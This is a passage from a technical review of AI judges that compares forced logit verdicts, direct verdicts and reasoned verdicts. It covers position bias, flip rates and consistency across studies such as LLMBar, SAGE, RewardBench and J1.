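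| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

The mixed column uses the first token where the judge began with a verdict, and the written verdict elsewhere. The two flip rates in the first row are therefore equal by definition, so they don't show whether writing would have made a difference there.

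In the pooled set of 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge didn't lead with a verdict, the forced reading flipped on 829 (89.7%) and the written verdict on 439 (47.5%). The difference is 42.2 points, with a 95% interval from 36.5 to 46.7. On 420 pairs, only one of the two flipped, and in 405 of those it was the forced reading.

With two verdict tokens and no ties, a flip means that the judge chose the same slot in both orders. In 827 of the 829 flips, that was the first slot, so the forced reading mostly reflected which response came first.

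Accuracy differed by less than one point between the methods in seven of the ten conditions tested, and by at most 6.7 points. A judge that picks the same slot in both orders is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% on that pair. The written verdicts on these pairs were also close to chance. Forcing a verdict therefore had little effect on accuracy, even though it changed the flip rate a great deal.

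Villuri and colleagues conclude that the forced reading misleads people who audit a judge much more than people who use one. That is reasonable if the user randomises the order of the answers, but a user who always puts the same system's answer first would count nearly all of these undecided pairs as wins for that system.

The published rates also imply that, in the same five conditions, the judges flipped on about 76% of the pairs where they did lead with a verdict, which the pooled comparison leaves out. These are ordinary direct verdicts, which the judge would have started with anyway. Small Qwen3 models are therefore unreliable direct judges of JudgeBench's hard questions by either method, and reading logits makes them look even worse.

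A smaller problem is that judges that do lead with a verdict sometimes give one letter, then reason about the choice and end with the other. Qwen3-4B did this in 5.5% of the cases checked, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none. Phi almost always led with a verdict, so a judge that consistently answers first can still change its answer.

### Why a forced reading returns position

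Villuri and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, but the split between position (b) and content (q) suggests an explanation. A judge that is about to write "Let's compare" hasn't yet made the comparison, so its preference for the better response, q, may be close to zero. Its preference for the first slot, b, doesn't depend on a comparison, so even a small b would then decide which verdict token has the higher logit. Normalising over those two tokens hides how unlikely both were.

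A preference for the token X over Y could also explain the result, because X seems always to have named the first response. The pattern also held for A/B and 1/2, so a label preference would have to favour the earlier label in all three sets. Researchers could distinguish label preference from position preference by labelling the first response Y in half of the prompts.

### The choice of verdict tokens

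With only the two labels changed, Qwen3-8B led with a verdict on JudgeBench 50.6% of the time for X/Y, 66.1% for A/B and 67.6% for 1/2. The mixed flip rate rose in the same order, from 51.1% to 70.0% and 78.3%, so the labels that produced the most immediate verdicts also produced the most position bias. The flip rate rose partly because the mixed method lets the judge write only when it doesn't answer at once.

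Option labels also affect some models' answers outside judging. In *MORABLES* (2025), a multiple-choice test about the morals of fables, Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with letters than with numbers, Llama 3.3 did slightly worse, and GPT-4o did about the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies choices between short-term and long-term options, repeats every experiment with seven pairs of labels, including Roman numerals and plain symbols, and a judge audit could do the same.

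The task can matter more than the labels. With X/Y, Qwen3-8B began its response with a verdict on every LLMBar pair but on only 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs. The rate did not rise consistently with model size either, as it was 66.3% for the 1.7B model and 88.5% for the 4B. Llama-3.1-8B rarely opened with a valid letter on MMLU but almost always did so as a judge. A developer therefore has to measure the rate for the exact model, prompt and task in use.

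### How far the result extends, and what helps

The pooled result comes from one model family. Phi-3.5-mini had only 18 pairs without an immediate verdict and Llama-3.1-8B had one, too few to analyse in either case. Villuri and colleagues tested no frontier models, because those models' interfaces don't expose the logits. They also found no published position-bias figure based on a forced reading, so their result is a warning about the method and doesn't overturn any published figure.

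Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a much smaller effect. Forced and written verdicts from small open-weight judges agreed on 98.3% to 99.3% of pairwise judgments, and their accuracy differed by at most one point. The two studies are compatible if these judges nearly always began with a verdict, as Phi-3.5-mini, which both studies tested, did for Villuri and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues checked the probability of the verdict tokens but flagged only judgments where it fell below 0.1%, so a judge that was 99% likely to write something else would not have been flagged.

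The simplest remedy is to check whether the most likely first token is a verdict token, and let the judge write a response when it isn't. This needs no gold labels. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, the judges had to write for only 1,678 of 11,596 prompts, and the other 85.5% needed no generation. A verdict read from the first token is still an approximation, because the judge may reverse that verdict later in its response.

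Developers can also use prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:" for the model to continue. Cappelletti and colleagues used this to raise Llama-3.1-8B's share of valid first tokens on MMLU from 9.5% to 99.3%, and it improved accuracy on most of their benchmarks. It worked less well for Phi-4, which reached only 41.2%. Villuri and colleagues suggest prefilling for judges but didn't test it. It would make the first token a verdict more often, but the judge still couldn't compare the responses in writing before choosing, so its flip rate might remain high.

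### Requesting a direct answer and forcing one

Judges that are asked for one character but write more than that also complicate comparisons between direct and explain-first verdicts. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in question answering in general, not in judging. Researchers usually measure the benefit of written reasoning as accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy with a direct answer. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons the paper examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

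They therefore tested two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the researchers also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the reply after at most 16 more tokens. The model still writes a forced answer itself, unlike in a forced reading of logits. The main experiment covered 29 open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of logic and language tasks.

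On average, the models ran past 16 tokens in 43% of requested answers on each mathematics set and 32% on the logic and language tasks. Stricter wording helped, but the models still gave long answers a third of the time when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances". In a checked sample, between 44% and 68% of the long answers contained reasoning, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

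The effect on the measured benefit can be large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting on competition mathematics when they compared it with requested answers. Compared with forced answers, it gained 16.0 points. If long answers score like reasoned ones and short answers like forced ones, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

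where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, which predicts a gain of 3.4 points. Among the 29 models, switching from one kind of direct answer to the other changed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. The formula didn't help on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, where reasoning added little and many correct answers were long names.

A test of judges could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that explaining first improves a judge's accuracy by 10 points over a truly direct verdict, but the judge explains first anyway in 40% of its "direct" replies. The test would show a gain of about 6 points. The measured gain could be even smaller, because Ariel and colleagues found that models reason unprompted more often on harder questions, where reasoning may help most. A judge that follows the one-character instruction more strictly than another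 may also appear to benefit more from explaining, only because more of its "direct" verdicts were really direct.

The problem is probably smaller for pairwise verdicts than for mathematics. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six models not to think and looked for visible reasoning in their replies. They found the least on yes-or-no questions, more on multiple-choice questions and the most on open-ended ones. Listing the possible answers also made it easier for models to give only the answer. A pairwise judge has just two or three options. But Qwen3-8B failed to begin with a verdict on about half of the JudgeBench pairs, so researchers can't assume that a judge will comply.

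A test of direct verdicts should therefore report how often the replies were longer than a verdict, or prevent long replies. *Fairness or Fluency?* limits each reply to three tokens. This leaves no room for an explanation, but a reply that begins "Let's compare" is cut off before it gives a verdict.

Direct verdicts are harder to get from newer models. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. They also mention decision models, which score a fixed set of options in a single pass and return no text. Such a model could give only direct verdicts, but the experiments here don't include one as a judge.

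## Explaining or solving before the verdict

Papers on judging use "chain of thought" for two different prompts. With an explain-first prompt, the judge compares the candidates in writing and then chooses. With a solve-first prompt, it works out its own answer to the question and then compares the candidates with it. An explain-first comparison can justify a choice the judge made for some other reason, and a solve-first answer can repeat a candidate's mistake.

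### What the judge writes under each prompt

Suppose the question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, and the two candidates answer 19 and 20. A judge with an explain-first prompt might write that the second candidate shows its working while the first gives only a number, and choose the second. The prompt doesn't require it to work out which number is right. A judge with a solve-first prompt should rewrite the inequality as −15 < x < 5, count the 19 integers from −14 to 4, and mark the second candidate wrong.

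The default MT-Bench prompt is explain-first. Its "CoT" variant is solve-first, since it tells the judge to solve the question independently and step by step. Solve-first prompts are still in use. The judge prompt of the Arena-Hard-Auto leaderboard, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), requires the judge to write its own answer before judging any others.

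In both prompts, the judge sees the candidates c₁ and c₂ before it writes anything. Even when told to work "independently", a solve-first judge draws its solution s from P(s | q, c₁, c₂), while a model that sees only the question q draws it from P(s | q).

### The MT-Bench mathematics test

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each answered by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders, so each prompt produced 20 judgments. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times with the solve-first prompt, and 3 times when given a reference answer that it had written in a separate call.

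The difference between 6 and 3 is well within chance. Fisher's exact test starts from the total, which is 9 failures in 40 judgments. If the two prompts were equally good, the probability that k of those 9 failures came from the solve-first prompt would be

P(k) = C(20, k) · C(20, 9 − k) / C(40, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up P(6) to P(9) gives 0.225. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to 0.45, so two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much almost half the time.

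The same test gives 0.026 for 14 failures against 6, but it assumes independent judgments, and two judgments of the same pair of answers are not independent. If GPT-4 always failed in both orders or in neither, the result would amount to 7 questions out of 10 against 3, and the probability would rise to 0.18. All three prompts also used the same ten questions, so a paired test would be more suitable, but it needs the result for each question. Even in the best case for the reference prompt, where it removed three failures and added none, a paired test of 6 against 3 gives 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

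The solve-first prompt also replaces the default prompt's six general criteria with correctness and helpfulness, and adds an instruction to identify and correct mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from those changes. The test also counts only one kind of error, so a judge that called every answer wrong would have had no failures.

### Copying a candidate's mistake

The inequality question comes from one of the solve-first failures that Zheng and colleagues print. Assistant A correctly answered 19, without showing any working. Assistant B correctly derived −15 < x < 5 and listed the integers from −14 to 4, but counted them as 20. GPT-4's supposedly independent solution repeated B's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and GPT-4 then declared A wrong and chose B.

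When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it solved the problem differently, counting 10 integers from −5 to 4 and 9 from −14 to −6 for a total of 19. So GPT-4 could solve the problem, but not when the prompt included B's solution. This is probably because a language model can easily continue or repeat a worked solution in its prompt. The researchers report that GPT-4 made the same mistake as a candidate answer in many cases, but they give no count.

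An explain-first prompt allows a similar failure. In another example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. The candidates answered $115 and $295. With the default prompt, GPT-4 began by calling $295 correct, then calculated the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295. When asked to solve the problem separately, it got $280. Although the prompt asked for the comparison first and the verdict last, GPT-4 had in effect chosen in its first sentence, before doing the arithmetic.

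### LLMBar: explaining against a direct verdict

The mathematics test did not include direct verdicts for comparison. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) did include them in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, which tested five models of the time. They built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which only one response follows the instruction.

The 100 natural pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers removed or edited pairs where the label was a matter of taste. In one discarded pair, the instruction asked for any yes-or-no question, and one response asked about having lunch while the other asked about attending a meeting.

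In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response usually looks better. For the largest group, the researchers took an instruction, found a similar one, and used a good answer to that one as the wrong response. One instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side 4. The right response is just "96", and the wrong one is an explanation of the general formula in full sentences. For other groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or the misleading response, and the researchers wrote some pairs by hand. They dropped any pair that ChatGPT-based judges got right in a majority of eight attempts, then checked the rest themselves. In a sample of 80 pairs from the whole set, two experts chose the same response 94% of the time.

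The table compares the prompting strategies the researchers tried. Every prompt except the one in the first row includes a short list of rules, chiefly that following the instruction precisely comes before other qualities. With "swap", the model judges the pair in both orders, explaining each choice, and if the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and decides. With "discussion", several copies of the model argue in different roles. With "own criteria", the model first writes up to three questions that a good response to the instruction should satisfy, and with "own reference", it first writes its own answer. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on the natural pairs, then on the adversarial pairs.

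| Strategy | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-70B | PaLM 2 | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no rules | 93.5 / 73.1 | 79.0 / 32.0 | 77.0 / 32.6 | 82.0 / 60.7 | 76.0 / 47.6 |
| Direct | 95.5 / 80.8 | 81.5 / 30.6 | 80.5 / 37.1 | 83.0 / 65.2 | 74.0 / 51.4 |
| Explain-first | 94.5 / 76.6 | 74.0 / 33.2 | 75.5 / 39.0 | 73.0 / 55.1 | 57.0 / 50.4 |
| Swap | 94.5 / 80.1 | 77.5 / 33.3 | 75.5 / 36.7 | 84.0 / 63.2 | 65.5 / 47.8 |
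| Swap, final choice explained | 94.0 / 80.3 | 77.0 / 32.8 | 74.5 / 35.2 | 83.0 / 59.6 | 60.0 / 48.6 |
| Discussion | 91.5 / 78.9 | 77.0 / 34.0 | – | – | – |
| Own criteria | 93.0 / 82.0 | 81.5 / 37.3 | 79.5 / 38.3 | 81.0 / 66.1 | 68.0 / 50.2 |
| Own reference | 95.5 / 82.6 | 81.5 / 31.7 | 76.5 / 41.5 | 85.5 / 66.3 | 68.0 / 51.0 |
| Own criteria and reference | 96.0 / 82.8 | 82.5 / 38.9 | 76.0 / 43.4 | 86.5 / 69.5 | 62.5 / 51.3 |

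Comparing the third row with the second isolates the effect of explaining first, because both prompts include the rules. On natural pairs, explaining first lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by between 1 and 17 points. On adversarial pairs, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 4 points and PaLM 2's by about 10. GPT-4 still scored 3.5 points higher with the explain-first prompt than with the prompt in the first row, but that gain came from the rules rather than the explanation.

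ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 seem to gain a little from explaining on the adversarial pairs, but this is misleading. These judges couldn't call a tie, so they scored 50% on every pair that flipped. If f is the flip rate and a is the accuracy on pairs that didn't flip, then

accuracy = (1 − f) · a + f/2.

A judge that is usually wrong therefore gets a better score by contradicting itself more often. LLaMA-2's flip rate on the adversarial pairs rose from 28% to 49% when it explained first. Solving the formula for a shows that its accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from about 32% to 28%. ChatGPT's stayed at about 18%. (The filtering step had selected pairs that fooled ChatGPT, so its scores are unusually low.)

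Explaining first raised the flip rate of every judge. The average rate over the natural pairs and the four adversarial groups rose from 8% to 12% for GPT-4, from 26% to 56% for PaLM 2 and from 59% to 88% for Falcon. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favored the more polished response even more strongly than a direct verdict did, though they did not measure how often.

Arithmetic was an exception. In a separate set of pairs with two-digit additions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 63.9% with a direct verdict to 84.3% with an explanation. When the additions were in base 9, it scored 21.3% with a direct verdict and 22.2% with an explanation, both far worse than guessing. Its base-9 accuracy rose to 93.5% when it first wrote its own criteria and reference answer from the instruction alone, before seeing the candidates. It could apparently add in base 9, but it rarely did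 so correctly while comparing two finished answers.

### How reasoning sharpens the verdict

The LLMBar results count only the judge's final choice. Wang and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind the choice and found that written reasoning makes them more extreme. For a verdict with two options coded as 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the judge is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.318 and 0.215.

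This happens because the judge commits to one line of reasoning before it reaches the verdict. If r stands for a possible explanation, the judge's overall probability of choosing the first candidate is

P(first) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(first | r).

Suppose 60% of the explanations a judge might write favor the first candidate, and the judge is nearly certain of its verdict after writing one. A developer who reads the verdict token's probability after a single explanation will see about 99% or about 1%, not 60%, because the uncertainty now lies in which explanation the judge happened to write. Sampling many explanations and averaging the verdicts would recover that uncertainty, but would take many times as much computation. Wang and colleagues did not test this averaging.

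Whether the lost doubt matters depends on how the developer turns the probabilities into a result. The researchers compared two methods, the mode and the mean, both of which use the judge's verdicts from both orders. With the mode, the developer takes the likelier verdict in each order and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie, worth half a point. With the mean, the developer averages the probabilities from the two orders and picks the likelier candidate. In the invented example in the previous section, the judge gave response X a probability of 0.82 in one order and 0.40 in the other. The verdicts conflict, so the mode produces a tie. The mean is 0.61, so X wins under that method.

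The two methods agree whenever the judge prefers the same candidate in both orders. They differ only on flipped pairs, where the mode always earns half a point. If the mean picks the right candidate on a share m of the flipped pairs, then

accuracy by mean − accuracy by mode = f · (m − ½).

The next table shows how accurately four judges choose between two responses, with and without reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B is a small model trained specifically for judging.

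| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 → 89.7 | 88.6 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 → 58.9 | 74.2 → 68.6 | 76.2 → 63.0 | 80.0 → 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 → 53.8 | 63.9 → 59.1 | 51.5 → 51.5 | 73.5 → 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6 → 48.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 | 51.5 → 43.0 | 75.4 → 33.4 |

Removing the reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, which rose slightly on RewardBench and fell slightly on MT-Bench. The three small judges nearly always did worse without reasoning. Llama's loss on RewardBench came mostly from reasoning problems, where its accuracy by the mean fell from 78.3% to 64.6%. On ordinary chat, it rose from 90.5% to 93.0%.

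Wang and colleagues suggest that a pairwise choice is demanding because the judge has to read two responses and weigh them against each other. A strong model can do much of this before its first token. A weak one needs to write some of it down, and the benefit outweighs the loss of uncertainty in its verdict. Asking for two scores in the same prompt can also help, since the first score is a step towards the comparison. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench when it scored both responses without writing an explanation.

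That result is also a reason to interpret the 33.4% cautiously. A judge that couldn't tell the responses apart would score about 50%, so Prometheus must have systematically favored the worse response. It may have confused the verdict symbols, > for the first response and < for the second. The way the researchers got the verdict may also have contributed. For the three small judges, they prefilled the reply and read the next token, much like the forced readings that Villuri and colleagues found unreliable. Some of the loss for small judges may therefore come from forcing the verdict rather than from the missing explanation.

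The formula also shows how unstable some of these judges were. With reasoning, Prometheus gained 23.9 points on MT-Bench when the researchers switched from mode to mean. Since m can't exceed 1, it must have flipped on at least 48% of the pairs. The researchers also found that reasoning made severe position bias more common.

They recommend that judges give verdicts without reasoning, with large judges comparing pairs of responses and small judges scoring one response at a time. That advice is based on one strong model, which is no longer current, and one explain-first prompt for each task. They did not test a solve-first prompt, which would probably help most on the problems where Llama needed to reason.

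### SAGE: consistency with and without an explanation

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 newer models on SAGE, a test with no gold labels that measures only whether a judge is consistent. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of clearly different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality. For each question, the judge sees all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may call a tie.

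Let yᵢⱼ be the verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which the two orders disagree:

IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ], summed over the 15 pairs.

IPI is a flip rate that also counts pairs where an answer wins in one order and ties in the other. The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge always prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, whichever answer is shown first. Its IPI on these three answers is zero, but its TOV is 2, because one of the three preferences has to be reversed in both orders.

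TOV adds little information beyond IPI. Fixing each unstable pair means changing at least one verdict, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an IPI of 0.250 on the hard version, which implies a TOV of at least 3.75, and its actual TOV was 4.08. Most of the apparently illogical ranking therefore comes from the judge contradicting itself on single pairs.

In the main experiment, the prompt told the judges to explain before giving a verdict. For comparison, the researchers also told them to give only the verdict. The table shows IPI as a percentage (lower is better) for eight of the 13 judges, first with the explanation and then without.

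| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 → 8.2 | 25.0 → 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 → 9.5 | 26.9 → 26.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 → 18.0 | 41.3 → 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 → 19.1 | 41.5 → 55.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 → 15.2 | 43.6 → 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 → 12.9 | 46.7 → 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 → 15.2 | 50.2 → 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 → 36.4 | 57.3 → 62.5 |

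On the easy version, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation, though often only slightly. On the hard version, Feng and colleagues report that weaker judges became less consistent, while the best ones stayed as consistent or became more so. Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, as do the two most consistent judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

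The split is imperfect, however. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, became much more consistent without an explanation. So did DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers count among the top models, although with an explanation it ranked only eleventh of 13 for consistency on the hard version. A reasoning model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, so telling it to skip the explanation removes only the visible part.

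A prompt that makes a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate. Across the 13 judges, the more consistent ones (those with a lower IPI) tended to make fewer errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that correlation compares different models, not different prompts for the same model.

SAGE and LLMBar also report different effects on consistency. Explaining first made all five LLMBar judges flip more often, but made most SAGE judges steadier on easy pairs. The models they tested are two years apart, and SAGE allows ties, which let a judge be consistent when it has no clear preference. A developer can't assume either result will hold for a new judge, and needs to measure its flip rate with and without the explanation.

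Having the judge write its criteria first helped more reliably. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. They conclude that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. LLMBar's similar "own criteria" strategy raised adversarial accuracy for four of the five judges. A judge that has fixed its criteria in advance is less able to choose criteria that favor a particular response.

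### When the explanation follows the slot

An example from Zheng and colleagues shows that a judge can shift its standards for the same pair of answers when their order changes. GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a user's question about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and said it covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code and language. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 called that one more detailed and wider in range, and mentioned its advice on titles, eye contact and communication style.

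The two answers are almost evenly matched. Each has seven bullet points, and five topics appear in both: greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5's answer adds dress and language, while Vicuna's adds meetings and communication. GPT-4 could therefore defend either choice by pointing to two topics that the other answer lacked. In each order, it cited real differences but counted only those that favored the answer shown first.

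Someone who read just one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect position bias, because neither mentions the order of the answers. An explanation can likewise leave out the influence of a model's name. This also limits what we can conclude from the MT-Bench labellers' reactions. They usually found GPT-4's explanations reasonable even when they had disagreed with its choice, but on a close pair GPT-4 might have written an equally reasonable explanation for the opposite choice.

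## Reasoning models as judges

A developer can use an explain-first or solve-first prompt to ask an ordinary model to reason before it chooses. A reasoning model does this unprompted because its developers trained it to, usually by rewarding correct final answers. Before any visible text, it writes a long chain of thought in which it may recheck a calculation or change its initial judgment.

When the judge is a reasoning model, the format of its reply no longer shows how it reached its verdict. A model that replies with a single letter may have written hundreds of tokens of reasoning first. If the prompt asks for an explanation, the model has probably decided before writing it.

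Many flagship models always reason, so developers can no longer get a truly direct verdict from them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used five models from 2026 as judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, required hidden reasoning, which the researchers set to low effort.

Reasoning also uses output tokens, so a three-token limit that suits a direct verdict would cut off a reasoning model before it gave one. Norman and colleagues suppressed the built-in reasoning of seven of their 21 judges, partly to prevent this. They had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, as reasoning models, would have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini did, at 0.038. Because the reasoning was suppressed, this result can't show whether reasoning reduces the bias.

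### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models have a thinking mode that developers can switch off, which allows a cleaner comparison of the same model with and without thinking. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off, presenting every pair in both orders. They also tried other ways to improve the non-thinking mode. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and computation relative to the plain prompt.

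| Method | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Several runs combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

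Thinking added about 19 points on both hard chat and reasoning pairs. No other method came close on either, although providing a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave roughly half the gain. Combining several runs of the non-thinking judge tripled the computation and barely helped, so the benefit of thinking doesn't come just from using more computation.

Thinking is cheap here because a judge's prompt is long. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it reads or writes. If the plain reply is very short, a prompt of P tokens and a chain of thought of T tokens give

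relative compute ≈ 1 + T/P.

The figure for hard chat was 1.87, so the reasoning was a little shorter than the prompt. The delay grows by more than this because a model processes its prompt in parallel but generates text one token at a time.

Safety was the exception. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, thinking left safety accuracy at about 72%, while the rubric raised it to 84%. The rubric described correct refusals and penalised refusing harmless requests. These rules depend on the developer's policy, so a judge can't work them out by thinking longer. A thinking judge with a rubric might do better still, but the published comparison reports thinking results only with the plain prompt.

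With thinking on, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 47% on hard chat and 48% on safety, below the 50% it would have scored by always choosing the first response. Thinking still raised its accuracy from 64% to 83% on easy chat and from 52% to 70% on reasoning pairs, so the model was a poor judge mainly where the worse response was deceptive or the criteria were specialised.

Jayarao and colleagues also measured consistency on a sample of 1,000 examples. When the two answers swapped places, the 4B model kept its choice on 83.4% of pairs without thinking and 91.3% with it. These figures are averages over the four categories, and the gain varied widely between them. Consistency stayed at 95.3% on easy chat but rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning pairs.

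Some of this gain probably comes from less randomness rather than less position bias. The researchers sampled the replies, so a verdict could change even if the prompt stayed the same. They roughly measured how often this happens in another test, which added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as one saying that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. This changed 10.8% of verdicts without thinking and 6.2% with it, while swapping the order changed 16.6% without thinking and 8.7% with it. If the changes from the irrelevant sentence were only noise, thinking reduced the effect of order itself from 5.8 percentage points to 2.5.

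A study of simple factual comparisons, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, suggests why reasoning helps. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models would have been right more often if they had followed their own figures. The order of the two names influenced their choices more than any other surface cue in the study. When the models wrote out their reasoning, their choices followed their figures more closely. A judge may similarly be able to recognise an error but not use that knowledge until it works through the answer.

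Asking a model to reason doesn't always have this effect, however. RewardBench's hard chat set consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, and explaining first had lowered GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar. These opposite results suggest that training a model to reason has a different effect from asking it for an explanation, although GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B are too different to compare directly and GPT-4 started from a much higher score.

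### Training a judge to reason

General reasoning models mostly learn from problems with checkable answers. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned judging into such a problem by building 22,000 pairs, without human labels, in which one response was known to be worse. For 17,000 real user requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which produced a fluent response to the wrong question. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer.

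The training prompt combines the explain-first and solve-first approaches. It asks the judge to state its criteria, compare the responses in detail and, when helpful, write a reference answer, all before the verdict. The judge, which starts as an ordinary Llama model, makes five attempts at each prompt. An attempt earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others on the same prompt:

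advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the five verdicts are right, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each right attempt gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. Training then raises the probability of everything in the right attempts, including the reasoning, and lowers it for the wrong ones. Although nobody grades the reasoning itself, the judges learned to set criteria, write reference answers and recheck their conclusions.

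To handle answer order, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and in one variant they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both. The table gives the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders and the flip rate, in percent. PPE Correctness contains pairs of answers to checkable questions.

| Judge | PPE, both right | PPE, flip rate | JudgeBench, both right | JudgeBench, flip rate |
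|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1-8B, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| J1-8B, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1-8B, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1-70B, both orders | 72.9 in one order; 61.2 in both | 21.9 | 60.0 | 20.6 |

The consistency reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate at picking the better response. On PPE Correctness, the flip rate fell by 8.1 points compared with training on both orders. The share of pairs right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, so the share wrong in both must have risen by about 3.3 points. Accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. Even the 70B judge flipped on a fifth of the pairs.

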